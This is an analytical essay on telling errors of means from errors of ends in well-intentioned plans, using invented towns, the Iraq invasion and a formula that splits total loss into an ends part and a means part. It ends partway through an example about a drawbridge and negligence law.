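# Errors of means and errors of ends in well-intentioned plans that went wrong

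## Two ways a well-meant plan can fail

A well-meant plan can do harm through an error of means or an error of ends. In an error of means, the planners pursue a worthwhile goal but misjudge causes and effects or carry out the plan badly. In an error of ends, they pursue the wrong goal, so achieving it does the damage. The difference matters when deciding what to do next, because better forecasts and better managers can rescue a plan with a sound goal but tend to increase the harm from a plan with a bad one.

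Aristotle draws this distinction in Book VII, chapter 13 of the *Politics* (in *The Complete Aristotle*), where he asks what makes a city happy and well governed. He writes that well-being requires choosing a right end and finding the actions that lead to it. People can have the right end but fail to attain it, succeed in the means to a bad end, or fail in both. His example is a physician, who may not understand what health is and may also use a treatment that doesn't produce the result he wants. Adding the case in which both go right gives four cells, filled here with two invented towns.

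| | The means work | The means fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Right end** | A town wants all its children to read. It hires tutors, and the children learn. | The same town buys a reading course that teaches nothing, and the children leave school unable to read. |
| **Wrong end** | A town wants its children to give up the local dialect, for their own good. The schools manage it, and the children can no longer talk with their grandparents. | The teachers punish dialect in class. The children go on speaking it at home and learn to hate school. |

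The town with the useless reading course needs a better course. In the town whose teachers punish dialect, incompetent teaching did some harm of its own, but it also kept the dialect alive. A consultant who improved only the teaching method would make the plan a complete failure, because the dialect would then die out.

### What the terms cover

An end is what the planners want a plan to achieve, stated at a specified level of generality. Means are the actions they choose to reach that end, together with the beliefs about cause and effect behind the choice. An error of means is a failure that better forecasting, planning or execution would have prevented with the end unchanged. An error of ends is a failure that would remain, or grow, if someone pursued the same end with full competence. To sort a real case, we ask whether the harm would have disappeared had the planners pursued the same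 end with the best forecasting and execution available at the time (the competence test). The answer can change with the end we choose to test, since the town might give either "no dialect in the schoolyard" or "a better life for the children" as its end. One plan can contain errors of both kinds, so we apply the test to each harm separately.

Errors of means take several forms. In a wrong forecast, the planners hold a false belief about what their action will cause, as when the town wrongly thinks the reading course works. In bad execution, the planners' belief is correct but people carry out the plan poorly, as when the course works but half the teachers never use it. In an unheeded warning, someone correctly forecasts the result before the decision, but the forecast doesn't change it. For example, a teacher who had tried the course elsewhere might have written to the council, which either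 never read her letter or read it and thought she was mistaken. If the council believed her but bought the course anyway because the supplier was a friend, the problem is what the council cared about, and the case starts to become an error of ends.

Bad luck is different from error. If a flood destroys the school in a town that has never flooded before, the council has made no error. Aristotle also treated fortune separately. Just before the passage on ends and means, he breaks off a discussion of practical details by remarking that carrying them out will depend on fortune. A little later he distinguishes people who miss happiness through some accident or defect of nature from people who have the conditions for it but "go utterly wrong from the first" in pursuing it.

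A plan counts as well-intentioned if the planners sincerely expected it to benefit the people it affected, or the public. Because only their beliefs matter, a plan can qualify even if it was patronising, if the planners also hoped for promotion, or if they knowingly put a burden on some people for the sake of the rest. Even a fanatic's plan qualifies if he sincerely thinks that persecution will improve everyone's lives. The definition is this broad because also requiring a good goal would rule out errors of ends by definition.

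Swindles and plunder fall outside the definition, as do some national disasters that outsiders blame on ignorance. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Why Nations Fail* that the leaders of African countries that have stayed poor kept bad institutions to enrich themselves or to buy the support they needed to stay in power, not because they mistook those institutions for good economics. Sincerity is hard to establish afterwards, since planners who have failed have good reason to claim that they meant well.

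### Can an end be wrong at all?

Some philosophers would deny that the bottom row of the table contains mistakes. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, that reason can't show people that they want the wrong thing. An older tradition held that reason should govern the passions, which implies that it can. Mattey, in a set of notes on Hume of the same title, traces this tradition back at least to Plato's *Republic* and names the Stoics as its most prominent advocates.

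Hume argues that reasoning either compares ideas, as mathematics does, or works out causes and effects from experience. Mathematics by itself moves nobody to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. Knowledge of causes doesn't move anyone either, unless they already care about the cause or the effect. So reason can direct an impulse but cannot produce one, and since only a contrary impulse can stop an impulse, reason cannot stop one either. Hume's second argument is that beliefs can be false because they represent the world, whereas a passion represents nothing, any more than being thirsty or over five feet tall does, and so cannot contradict the truth.

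This leaves only two ways for a desire to be unreasonable. It may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, or the person may choose means that are insufficient for the end. Even then, Hume says, the fault lies in the judgement and not in the desire. His best-known illustration is that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. If we apply this argument to plans, everything that reason can fault is an error of means, so a council that understood the facts, chose effective methods and wiped out the dialect has made no mistake.

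The answer to Hume depends on the standard of judgement, meaning the values we use to judge an outcome bad. This standard could be the planners' own considered values, the interests of the people affected, or a moral standard independent of both.

Hume explains most of how a goal can be wrong by the planners' own values. The goal may rest on a false picture of what success would be like. In Hume's example, a man longs for a fruit until he learns that it tastes bad. The council may likewise discover, once the dialect has gone, that it never wanted what it got. A goal may also serve a passing enthusiasm at the expense of something the planners care about more steadily. Hume describes calm passions, among them benevolence, kindness to children and a general appetite for good, which people mistake for reason because they cause so little commotion. For him, strength of mind means that the calm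 passions prevail over the violent ones.

A false picture of success differs from other wrong forecasts because a true picture would have led the council to drop the end, whereas better foresight corrects an error of means without changing the end. Hume thinks it is not contrary to reason to prefer what one acknowledges to be one's own lesser good to one's greater good. By his account, a council that knew it cared more about the grandparents and went ahead anyway would not be unreasonable. It would still have failed by its own values, which is enough to count as failure under this standard.

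Hume's objection has less force if the standard is the interests of those affected. Whether the children end up worse off is a matter of fact, and Hume agrees that reason can discover facts. He would add that this fact need not move a planner who doesn't care about the children, but a well-intentioned planner cares by definition. Such a planner wrongly expected to benefit people, which is a kind of fault Hume recognises. The harder disputes under this standard are about whose interests count and who gets to say what they are. The council included neither the grandparents, who lose conversations with their grandchild, nor the grandchild, who may get a better job in the capital.

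An independent moral standard requires rejecting Hume's premise. Aristotle rejects it when he defines happiness as the realisation and perfect exercise of virtue. He also treats some goods as conditional. Just punishments, for example, are good only because we cannot do without them, and it would be better if no state needed any. On this view, a city that sought wealth, got it, and left every citizen content could still have chosen the wrong end. An independent standard is attractive because it lets us criticise even a plan that satisfied everyone, but anyone who doesn't share Aristotle's account of virtue has no particular reason to accept the criticism.

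The first two standards are probably enough for most policy failures. Neither requires refuting Hume, since the planners nearly always claimed to be helping someone. But the standards can lead to different judgments of the same plan, so a charge of "wrong end" means little until the critic says which standard he is using.

### Merton's five sources

Sociologists approached the problem through prediction. In "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" (1936), Robert K. Merton listed five reasons why people fail to foresee the consequences of their actions. Mica (2015), in *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, reports that scholars almost unanimously credit the article with launching the sociological debate. She also found that later writers accepted, extended or incorporated the list, changed its subject, or replaced it with another author's,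 often without knowing of one another's revisions. Fitting Merton's reasons into Aristotle's table takes some judgement, because he was not trying to separate means from ends.

| Merton's source | What happens | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | The planners lack knowledge that they would need. | Error of means if they could have found out; bad luck if nobody could |
| Error | They misread the situation, pick the wrong action or carry it out badly, often because they assume that what worked before will work again. | Error of means |
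| Imperious immediacy of interest | They want the immediate result so much that they do not look beyond it. | No clean place |
| Basic values | Their values demand the action, so they do not ask what else will follow. | No clean place |
| Self-defeating prediction | A public forecast changes how people behave and so makes itself false. | Error of means, if the planners could have allowed for the effect |

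Merton's example of a self-defeating prediction was Marx's forecast of growing misery among workers, which encouraged them to organise and so slowed the process he had predicted. In discussing ignorance, Merton pointed out that gathering knowledge takes time and energy, so it can be sensible to act without learning everything one could. Both entries still concern beliefs about cause and effect.

Immediacy of interest is harder to classify. A mayor might be so eager to give people work before winter that he sends every idle man to fell the forest above the town, without asking what will hold the soil in spring. The resulting mudslide looks like a forecasting failure, since anyone who had looked at the slope could have seen it coming, but the mayor didn't look because he wanted so badly to provide work. If a forecast would have led him to stop the felling, he made an error of means. If he would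 have read it and carried on, he gave too little weight to the people living below the slope, and his priorities were at fault. With historical mayors, we can only guess which they would have done, and the strength of their wish is a reason to doubt that they would have read the forecast at all.

Basic values are also awkward, because the table has no cell for a conflict between a value and its own long-run effects. Merton drew on Max Weber's account of Protestant ascetics, who worked hard and spent little out of religious duty, and so accumulated wealth that eroded their asceticism. They carried out their duty correctly, and a forecast might not have changed what they did, because they weren't acting for the sake of the consequences. Yet it's far from obvious that diligence and thrift were the wrong aims.

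The typology has a larger gap, at least for this report's purposes. All five sources are reasons why people fail to foresee something. The list therefore omits the clearest case of an error of ends, a planner who foresees the outcome exactly, wants it, achieves it and does harm by it.

### An early list that includes wrong values

*Ways To Go Wrong*, in the last chapter of Herman Kahn and Anthony J. Wiener's book *The Year 2000*, sets out ten "pitfalls" that lead social decisions to undesirable results. Kahn founded the Hudson Institute, an American policy research organisation. Muehlhauser (2017) dates the book to 1967 and ranks it among the most famous and respected products of professional futurism.

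Several of the pitfalls are plain errors of means. Under "inadequate thought", Kahn and Wiener describe plans that work if a few specially selected assumptions hold but fail under a quite likely variation. Under "inappropriate models", they give the example of people who believe that poverty causes unrest in poor countries and conclude that foreign aid will reduce the unrest. They think development is itself disruptive and usually increases violence. They also describe programmes that one group initiates, another formulates and a third sets up, while a fourth carries them out and determines what they actually accomplish.

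Two entries deal with bad luck. In one, the planners lack information and have no sign that it is missing, so in a sense they make no mistake. In the other, they judge the odds correctly and something unlikely happens anyway. Bad luck does not always excuse a failed plan, though, because good planning also limits the damage an unlikely event can do.

How much planners could have foreseen also varies a great deal by subject, as the book's own forecasts illustrate. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed the hundred technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener thought very likely by the end of the century. Fewer than half of the forecasts were good and timely, but about 80% of those in computers and communication were. Someone who misjudged the future of computing in 1967 therefore had less reason to blame bad luck than someone who misjudged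 most other technologies.

Kahn and Wiener's eighth pitfall, "inappropriate values", belongs in the bottom row of the table. One form is holding values that do not suit the future. They suggest that the medieval church would have resisted the Renaissance more strongly had it understood that secularisation would follow, and that kings would have fought the rise of the bourgeoisie sooner. For anyone who welcomes a secular Europe, better forecasting by the church would therefore have made matters worse. The other form is treating a means as an end in itself and continuing to pursue it after conditions have changed. When people pursue a measurable stand-in for the real end, such as test scores instead of reading, that stand-in is a proxy target.

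Like Merton's two borderline cases, other pitfalls can be errors of means or of ends. Planners can give too little weight to the distant future because they misjudge how likely a distant harm is, which is a matter of forecasting, or because they care too little about the people who will suffer it. Kahn and Wiener find it hard to imagine a Virginia planter in 1620 wanting to stop the slave trade because it might lead to civil war in 1861. A planter who opposed it on moral grounds would have needed no forecast, and events would have proved him right. They also consider whether people judge consequences so badly that absolute prohibitions would lead to better ones. They find this persuasive on many issues, though in times of rapid change they would still rather rely on fallible assessments than on received doctrine. So acting on basic values without weighing the consequences, which Merton listed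 as a source of surprises, can sometimes be the safer policy.

Their list also includes outcomes that no one planned. When the price of wheat falls, each farmer may grow more to keep up his income, and together they push the price down further. Aristotle's table applies to a planner with an end, but here there are only many people, each with a small, reasonable plan.

### Unintended and unanticipated harm

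Planners anticipate whatever they intend, but they can also anticipate a harm without intending it, as a doctor does when prescribing a drug with known side effects. Writers on policy nevertheless often use "unintended consequences" to mean harms that nobody foresaw. Merton used "unanticipated" in the title of his 1936 paper but treated "unintended" and "unanticipated" as synonyms in his later *Social Theory and Social Structure*, and most of the field followed him.

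Confusing the two kinds of error can make planners look more ignorant than they were. According to Susan Greenhalgh's *Just One Child* (2008), the makers of China's one-child policy foresaw that it would lead to a surplus of boys, went ahead, and kept the subject out of public debate. In 2010 China recorded about 118 newborn boys for every 100 girls, and scholars often describe this imbalance as an unintended consequence of the policy. Daniel Ellsberg made a similar case about the Vietnam War in *Papers on the War* (1972). He found that specialists had told American presidents in striking detail what would happen, and that the presidents went on, presumably because the alternatives looked worse in the short run. Many Americans believed instead that their presidents had stumbled into a quagmire one small step at a time.

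Harm that nobody anticipated suggests a wrong forecast or bad luck. If the planners did anticipate the harm, the kind of error depends on why they accepted it. They may have chosen the lesser evil, in which case there may be no error at all. They may have gambled that the harm would stay small, which is a forecast that can be wrong. Or they may have cared too little about the people who would be harmed, which is an error of ends.

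Whether the planners deserve blame is a separate question, which philosophers discuss under the doctrine of double effect. The doctrine goes back to Thomas Aquinas. It permits an act with a foreseen bad effect if the act itself is good or neutral, the agent neither intends the harm nor uses it to produce the good effect, and there is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the harm. A planner could meet all these conditions and still have aimed at something not worth having.

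An AI system that forecasts well and executes reliably could prevent many errors of means, but if the end is wrong, the same help may cause the harm sooner and more completely. Speed makes this worse. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that people may not understand how a machine performs a task until long after it has finished, when their criticism can no longer prevent the damage.

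## Which goal counts as the end

To apply the competence test, we ask what would have happened if the planners had pursued the same end with more skill, so we first have to decide what the end was. That's harder than it sounds, because people want most things for the sake of something else. The council in the dialect town wanted children to give up the dialect so that they would speak the national language well, and wanted them to speak it well so that they could find work. The same mistake can be an error of ends or of means, depending on which of these goals we treat as the end.

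### A chain of goals

Herbert Simon (1997) called this arrangement a hierarchy of ends in *Administrative Behavior*, a study of decisions in organisations first published in 1947. Each level is an end relative to the levels below it and a means relative to those above it. The council's hierarchy might look like this.

| Level | What the council wants | The belief that connects it to the level above |
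|---|---|---|
| 5 | The children live good lives. | None, since the council wants this for its own sake. |
| 4 | They find well-paid work in the capital. | Well-paid work makes for a good life. |
| 3 | They speak the national language fluently. | Employers in the capital insist on it. |
| 2 | They give up the dialect. | A child can't master the national language while speaking dialect. |
| 1 | Teachers punish dialect in class. | Children stop doing what teachers punish. |

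Suppose the belief at level 2 is false, and children can easily master both the dialect and the national language. The teachers do their work well, the dialect dies out, and the children speak the national language no better than they would have otherwise. If the end was to get rid of the dialect, this is an error of ends, because competent teaching caused the harm. If the end was fluency, it is an error of means, because the council chose a useless method and would have learned this from better research. In general, a false belief connecting two levels produces an error of means when we place the end above it and an error of ends when we place the end below.

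This lets anyone arguing about a failure bias the judgement by choosing the level that suits them. The council's defenders can move up the table to an end that nobody would criticise, so that every mistake looks like an error of means. Its critics can move down until the council seems to have wanted only silence in the schoolyard. But even at level 5, the council's end could be wrong if its idea of a good life had no place for grandparents.

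Simon acknowledged that the hierarchy has limits, one of which is that it doesn't fully separate questions of fact from questions of value. At level 4, for example, whether work in the capital makes for a good life depends partly on what happens to people who move there, which the council could find out, and partly on what a good life is, which a survey can't settle.

The levels still matter in practice because different people are responsible for them. A teacher receives the level 2 goal as an instruction and can't repair the plan by teaching better, but the council can withdraw the instruction. *Ends and Means in Planning*, by the political scientist Edward Banfield, defines planning as good if the chosen means are likely to attain the ends. By that definition, the council planned well at level 2 and badly at level 3.

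### Choosing ends and means together

Simon's hierarchy is easiest to use when planners know what they want before they decide what to do. Charles Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, argued that planners don't know this in advance when the question is difficult. He imagined an administrator making policy on inflation. In principle, the administrator could rank all the values at stake, such as full employment, reasonable business profits, protection of small savings and prevention of a stock market crash, and then rate every possible outcome by how well it serves them. Lindblom thought this method could work only on very simple problems, because nobody can systematically compare so many values.

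Lindblom argued that, in practice, administrators make limited comparisons between particular policies. In a table reproduced in the University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, he describes the choice of goals and the analysis of policies under this method as "closely intertwined". An official may not know how much unemployment she would accept for stable prices until she compares two proposals. When she picks one, she also decides how to weigh those two goals. Lindblom also observed that officials often agree on a policy without agreeing on what it is for.

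If he is right, planners often fix no end in advance, but we can still examine the trade they accepted. Suppose the official accepts a rise in unemployment that she expects to be small, and it turns out to be large. She has made an error of means. If she correctly expects the large rise and accepts it for a trivial gain in price stability, she has weighed the values badly, which is an error of ends. If a coalition agrees only on the policy, its members may have made different errors by supporting it.

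The American philosopher John Dewey also questioned whether ends are fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* gives his example of a newborn who cries from hunger, at first with no purpose. The baby notices that crying leads to a feed and begins to cry in order to get relief. The goal comes from experience with crying, which then becomes the means. Dewey thought that adults also revise their ends as they try out means and learn what those ends involve.

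One reply is that Dewey confuses a goal with a plan for reaching it. The baby may have wanted relief all along and only learned how to get it. I think a weaker version of his account still holds, as a reason to specify when a person held a given end.

In the first year, before anyone has seen the effects, the council might reasonably aim to end the dialect. By the fifth year, when grandparents are complaining that they can't follow what the children say, the same aim is much harder to defend. Judging only the original decision would miss the mistake, which is keeping the aim after experience has counted against it.

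### Solving the wrong problem

Planning theorists call a mistake in the middle of the hierarchy an error of the third kind. Statisticians call a false alarm an error of the first kind and a missed effect an error of the second kind. Mitroff and Featheringham (1974), in *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, added a third, by which they meant the chance that people have found an answer to the wrong problem and left the one that mattered unsolved. Other writers use the term for the mistake itself, as in *Dialectical Decision Theory*, a paper in *Management Science*.

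The council made this kind of mistake when it solved the problem "our children speak dialect", although the trouble was that the children might not find work. Its solution was excellent for the problem it had set itself, so the fault is visible only when the solution is judged against the goal behind that problem. Planners can make the same mistake by meeting a proxy target instead of the real goal, and engineers can make it by working from a mistaken requirement. Planners who stated the problem correctly but miscalculated can redo the analysis, while those who stated it wrongly have to give up their solution and restate the problem.

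Professional training is one reason people solve the wrong problem. According to *Problem Defining and the Consulting Process*, an industrial engineer who visits a troubled company tends to see an inefficient flow of materials where another consultant sees a badly designed organisation. Each may then solve the problem he was trained to see. Mitroff and Silvers (2009) argue in *Dirty Rotten Strategies* that people can never be sure whether they have chosen the wrong problem, although some signals can alert them. We can call a problem wrong only by comparing it with some higher goal, so we still have to choose which goal counts as the end.

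### The invasion of Iraq at three levels

In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq with British support and overthrew Saddam Hussein. More than 100,000 Iraqis had died in the war by the time Britain withdrew its combat forces in 2009, along with nearly 4,500 Americans and 179 British soldiers, according to MPR News' *Iraq inquiry chief* (2016). The Iraq Inquiry (2016), led by the retired civil servant John Chilcot, spent seven years examining Britain's part in the war. Seth Center wrote in his introduction to a scholarly roundtable for ISSF that most observers concluded the inquiry's report confirmed what they already believed. This is less surprising if the war's defenders and critics had different goals in mind.

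The two governments also had different goals. Up to the invasion, the United States explicitly sought to change the regime, while Britain's declared objective was to disarm Iraq. British ministers had legal advice that they could not adopt regime change as an objective, and they treated it as a means to disarmament. They also had a wider aim than disarmament, having defined their short-term objective in 1999 as reducing the threat Saddam posed to the region, "including by eliminating" his weapons programmes. The allies agreed on the invasion but not on its purpose, much as Lindblom would have expected.

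| If the end was to... | Did the invasion achieve it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| remove a weapons threat | The supposed stockpiles did not exist. | Error of means |
| change the regime | Yes | Error of ends, for any harm that a better occupation could not have prevented |
| make the region safer | No | Error of means |

If the goal of invading Iraq was to remove its weapons of mass destruction, the error was one of means. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies reported that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, had biological weapons and was making chemical weapons again. The WMD Commission (2005), led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, told President George W. Bush that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about these weapons. Removing a real threat of this kind would have been a reasonable end, but accurate knowledge would have taken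 away the reason for invading.

The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, its chapter on Iraq, describes how analysts began with the sensible hypothesis that a regime which had hidden weapons before was hiding them again, and gradually stopped questioning it. The commission did not accept bad luck as an excuse. When Iraq tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, most agencies took them for parts of uranium centrifuges. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, but analysts dismissed the rocket explanation as a cover story. Almost all their information about mobile biological weapons plants came from a single source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

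Better intelligence work would probably not have brought certainty. Only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew about some of his decisions to destroy weapons and stop research, and the commission thought that doubts would have remained even if an agency had reached one of those advisers. But the allies could also pursue disarmament through inspections, which did not require knowing in advance whether Iraq had weapons. By March 2003 inspectors were working in Iraq and expected more cooperation, and Iraq was destroying missiles that exceeded the permitted range. The Iraq Inquiry concluded that the war was not a last resort. The invasion also risked causing the danger it was meant to remove. British intelligence had warned that, if the regime collapsed, chemical and biological material might pass to terrorists.

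If the end was to change the regime, the intelligence failure matters much less. A planner who wanted Saddam gone whatever weapons he had could have invaded even with perfect intelligence. The invasion also succeeded in removing him, and much of the killing came afterwards. Some of that violence resulted from bad execution, which is an error of means even if the end was regime change. British troops entered Basra without instructions for dealing with looters. The American-led occupation authority dissolved the Iraqi army, which helped alienate the Sunni community and feed an insurgency.

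Other violence may have been unavoidable once the regime was overthrown. In September 2002 Jonathan Powell, chief of staff to the British prime minister Tony Blair, warned of "a terrible bloodletting of revenge after Saddam goes". To the extent that no occupation could have prevented this, the error was one of ends. The Inquiry could not identify an approach that would have guaranteed greater success in the circumstances of March 2003. This does not show that every approach would have failed, so the size of the error of ends remains uncertain. Whether the overthrow was a success also depends on the standard used. It achieved the American planners' declared aim, but Iraqis could reasonably disagree about whether it was worth the harm, depending on what they had suffered under Saddam and what they lost after him.

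If the end is a safer region, removing Saddam is again a means. Blair told Bush in July 2002 that Saddam's departure "would free up the region". That forecast turned out badly. The Inquiry found that events in Iraq between 2003 and 2009 undermined regional stability, partly by giving al-Qaeda space to operate and unsecured borders to cross. Few people would object to a safer region, so the failure was one of means. That includes the violence, which counted as an error of ends when the goal was set one level lower.

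Much of this third failure was a failure to act on warnings. Before the invasion, Blair's officials and ministers warned him that Iraqis might fight one another, that the period after the war would be "strategically decisive", and that American planning for it was rudimentary. In January 2003 Blair told Bush that internal fighting was the biggest risk they faced. Yet he did not make British participation conditional on a satisfactory plan for the aftermath. He later told the Inquiry that it was clear only in hindsight that the aftermath was the hard part, but the Inquiry disagreed.

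Britain also wanted to stay close to the United States. The Inquiry called this relationship a determining factor in the government's decisions. Blair believed that breaking with Washington would do major long-term damage. The Inquiry doubted that holding to Britain's own conditions would have had any lasting effect on the relationship, since the two countries had kept cooperating despite disagreements over Suez and Vietnam, and France and Germany seemed to have suffered no lasting harm from opposing the war. If the Inquiry was right, Britain made large sacrifices to protect a relationship that was not in much danger, which is another error of means.

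### How to settle on a level

Anyone classifying a failure needs a rule that stops them from choosing whichever goal suits their verdict. The first step is to state which level of goal they are judging and by what standard. For example, the claim that the Iraq war was an error of ends is too vague to test. It becomes specific enough to dispute if it says that the war, as a plan to change the regime and judged by the interests of Iraqis, was partly an error of ends.

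The next step is to find evidence, dating from when the plan was made, that the planners held the goal, because their later explanations are less reliable. When searchers failed to find stockpiles in Iraq, the British government began to emphasise Saddam's intentions, and the Inquiry noted that the explanation Blair gave in October 2004 for going to war was not the one he had given before it. Changing an explanation in this way differs from the revision of ends that Dewey described, because planners who learn from experience also change what they do next. The Inquiry identified several moments, especially in the first year of the occupation, when Britain could have substantially reconsidered its approach but did not.

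Statements from the time can also mislead. The House of Commons voted 412 to 149 for a motion about disarming Iraq, but ministers had a legal reason to describe the war in those terms. On the day the bombing began, Bush spoke of an outlaw regime with "weapons of mass murder" (report in the Congressional Record, 2004), although his government was openly seeking to remove that regime.

Asking what would have made the planners call off the plan helps identify its end. If the council would have left the dialect alone once the children spoke the national language well, fluency was its end. Disarmament alone would probably not have stopped the United States from invading Iraq. In February 2002 the head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service reported that the Americans were considering an ultimatum on inspections that Saddam would be unable to meet, and the ultimatum Bush finally issued gave Saddam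 48 hours to leave the country. Blair's end is harder to identify because he built his strategy around the return of inspectors but had also written to Bush in July 2002, "I will be with you, whatever."

Dewey thought that the care people take over the means shows how much they value an end better than their praise of it does. The Inquiry found a substantial gap, from the start, between Britain's ambitions for Iraq and the resources it was prepared to commit. Ministers may have cared less about a stable Iraq than they claimed. But they had also assumed that the United States would lead the postwar work and that the United Nations would take over, so the small commitment may instead reflect a bad forecast.

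When the verdicts at two levels differ, the last step is to report both, one for the goal the planners were actually working towards and one for the nearest higher goal it was meant to serve. The American plan involved a partial error of ends at the level of changing the regime and an error of means at the level of making the region safer. A future government could learn from the first verdict that a more efficient overthrow might still end in bloodshed, and from the second that it could still seek a safer region by other methods.

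## Testing whether better planning would have prevented the harm

Once we have settled on an end, we can apply the competence test by holding that end fixed, replacing the planners' forecasts and execution with the best attainable at the time, and asking what harm remains. Some of the remaining harm may not come from an error of ends, because some harm happens under any plan. A town in the path of a flood will lose houses however sensible its planners' goals are. So we also have to estimate how much harm would have remained under the best plan with a good end, and attribute only the harm above that amount to the error of ends.

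The planner we imagine knows whatever the real planners could have found out, including from people they never asked. She has the staff, money and tools they could have obtained. She doesn't know what nobody had yet discovered, and she has limited time to investigate. In the town that bought a useless reading course, she would have called a few towns that had already tried it and then bought a better course.

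### The loss in symbols

When a plan contains both kinds of error, a formula helps to separate them. The table defines the formula's symbols using another invented town, where the council pursues high scores in a national reading test although the parents want children who read well. The star marks a best action, not multiplication.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| V | The standard of judgement, as a number for how good an action's results are | How well the children end up reading |
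| U | The goal the planners pursue, also as a number | The children's test scores |
| a | What the planners did, including any bungling | Buy a weak course that half the teachers ignore |
| a∗V | The feasible action that does best by V | Teach reading as well as anyone could |
| a∗U | The feasible action that does best by U | Drill for the test as well as anyone could |

V(a) is then the value of what the council did, as judged by V, and the loss splits like this:

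V(a∗V) − V(a) = [V(a∗V) − V(a∗U)] + [V(a∗U) − V(a)]

The left side is the total loss, the gap between the best result the town could have had and the result it got. The first bracket is the ends part, which remains even if the council pursues its own goal perfectly. The second bracket is the means part, which comes from pursuing that goal badly. Since V measures everything in the formula, nobody has to convert test scores into reading ability. The goal U is used only to pick out the action a∗U.

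The total loss has the same form as regret. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines regret as the difference between the reward the best policy would earn and the reward the chosen policy earns.

The ends part can't be negative, because a∗V is by definition the feasible action that scores highest on V. The means part can be negative, because the action that best serves the planners' goal may do more damage than their clumsy attempt at it. Theorems on AI systems with misspecified objectives include the same possibility.

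Here are two examples. I made up all the numbers.

| | V(a∗V) | V(a∗U) | V(a) | Total loss | Ends part | Means part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town that pursues test scores | 100 | 70 | 10 | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| Town that suppresses its dialect | 100 | −200 | −50 | 150 | 300 | −150 |

In the first town, most children who can pass a reading test can read, so the council could have reached 70 even with the wrong goal. It got only 10 because it chose a bad course and ran it badly. Better planning would have prevented two thirds of the loss.

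In the second town, the teachers' incompetence limited the loss to 150. Fully competent teachers would have wiped out the dialect and raised the loss to 300.

Percentages don't work well in the second case, since they would attribute 200% of the loss to ends and −100% to means. It's clearer to say that competence would have increased the loss by 150.

The split also depends on the level at which we define the end. If the first council's end was really to have children who read well, then U is the same as V, the ends part is zero, and the whole loss of 90 comes from means.

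### Which error to correct first

The formula corrects the council's skill first and then its end. Reversing the order gives a different answer. To see this, suppose the first town's council, with the same poor skills, would have reached 30 if it had aimed at reading.

| | Actual skill | Full skill |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong end (test scores)** | 10 | 70 |
| **Right end (reading)** | 30 | 100 |

If we correct skill first, the town goes from 10 to 70 and then to 100, so we attribute 60 to means and 30 to ends. If we correct the end first, it goes from 10 to 30 and then to 100, so we attribute 70 to means and 20 to ends.

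The order of the two corrections matters because each adds more when the other is already in place. Better skill alone would gain the town 60 and a better end alone would gain it 20, but both together would gain it 90. The extra 10 comes only when a skilled council aims at the right thing, so it counts toward whichever correction is made second.

One solution is to average the results from the two orders. Ends then account for (30 + 20) / 2 = 25 and means for (60 + 70) / 2 = 65. This is the Shapley method from game theory, where it divides what several players earn together. *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis* (Shorrocks, 2013) builds on it a general framework for breaking down measures such as inequality.

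Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, explain that this decomposition is the only method with all four of these properties: the contributions add up to the total, the order of correction makes no difference, a factor that never changes the result gets zero, and the contributions are linear in the outcome, so doubling every value doubles them. However, it requires us to estimate more hypothetical cases. Splitting means into forecasting and execution would give three factors and eight combinations, only one of which we could observe. Audoly and colleagues also warn that the contributions can mislead when the outcome can be negative.

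The dialect town example shows why. Suppose the same clumsy teachers would have reached 20 if the council had given them a better end. Correcting the end first attributes 70 to ends and 80 to means, and averaging this with the earlier split gives 185 for ends and −35 for means. The −35 suggests that incompetence reduced the harm only slightly, although better teaching alone would have made the outcome worse by 150. The average is useful for dividing responsibility after the fact, but the original formula is the right one for predicting what better planners would do with the same goal, because it expresses the competence test directly.

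### Behaviour alone doesn't reveal the goal

The formula also assumes that we know U, which we can't recover just by watching what the planners do. Armstrong and Mindermann studied this problem for machines that try to infer people's goals from their behaviour. They describe a person as a goal plus a "planner", the process, including any biases, that turns the goal into actions. They prove that any goal is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

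Armstrong and Mindermann's proof allows some strange explanations of the dialect council's behavior. The council may have no preferences and punish dialect out of blind habit. It may be perfectly competent and want exactly what it did, including making children hate school. Or it may want the opposite and always choose the worst available action. Watching the council for longer doesn't help, because the proof assumes an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation.

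Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't rule these explanations out by preferring the simplest one either. If we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, the strange ones are among the simplest. Another explanation, which assumes exactly the opposite goal, is about as complex as the sensible one.

In practice, people often agree about who is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to mean that we share assumptions about what people want and how they go wrong, and that we can't derive these assumptions from observation alone. A historian relies on such assumptions when she reads a private letter and supposes its author mostly meant it. That seems reasonable to me, but it means we can't tell from a disaster alone, however well we describe it, which kind of error produced it.

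### Separating luck from error

A good decision can turn out badly, so the values in the formula have to be expected values. We multiply the value of each possible result by the probability the best forecaster of the time would have given it, then add up the products.

American negligence law has a similar rule. Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 that a person should be liable for failing to take a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of an injury multiplied by the size of the loss. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) built an experiment around this rule in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*. In their scenario, the city of Duluth has to decide whether to pay an operator for its new drawbridge through the winter, when no ships pass. Ice or debris might get stuck under the bridge and cause a flood, which an operator could prevent by raising the bridge. The operator costs $100,000 a year and a flood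 would cost $1,000,000, so hiring one makes sense if the yearly chance of a flood is above 10%.

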